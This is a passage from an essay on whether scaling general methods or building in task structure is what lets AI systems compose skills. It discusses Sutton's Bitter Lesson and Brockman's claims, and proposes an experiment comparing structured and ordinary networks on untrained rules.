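Defenders of scaling reply that more general methods have often overtaken AI systems with human insight built in. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called this the Bitter Lesson. Transformer gives the example of a 1970s program for diagnosing infections, which used hundreds of rules collected from doctors but missed whatever the doctors couldn't put into words. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, considers the debate about how far text models can go "definitively answered" (Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). He expects them to reach artificial general intelligence, which is a much broader claim than saying they will combine skills reliably.

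The Bitter Lesson describes a pattern in the history of AI, so it can't rule out an exception. Nor does it imply that structure is unimportant, since the transformer was a new design. Structure that contains knowledge of a particular task has tended to lose to more general methods, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that task-specific harness designs make a negligible difference to overall capability. Storing long inputs outside the model and calling fresh copies of it are general techniques, so a defender of scaling can welcome them.

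A fair comparison would give a structured system and an ordinary network the same data and computing power at several scales, then test both on rules missing from training, such as "repeat nine times". If composition requires built-in structure, the ordinary network should keep failing on such rules as its training grows larger and more varied, while the structured system succeeds. If general methods are enough, the gap should close. The test should also include kinds of problems that the structured system's designers did not have in mind, because a system that works only on syllogisms would not answer Sutton's argument for general methods.
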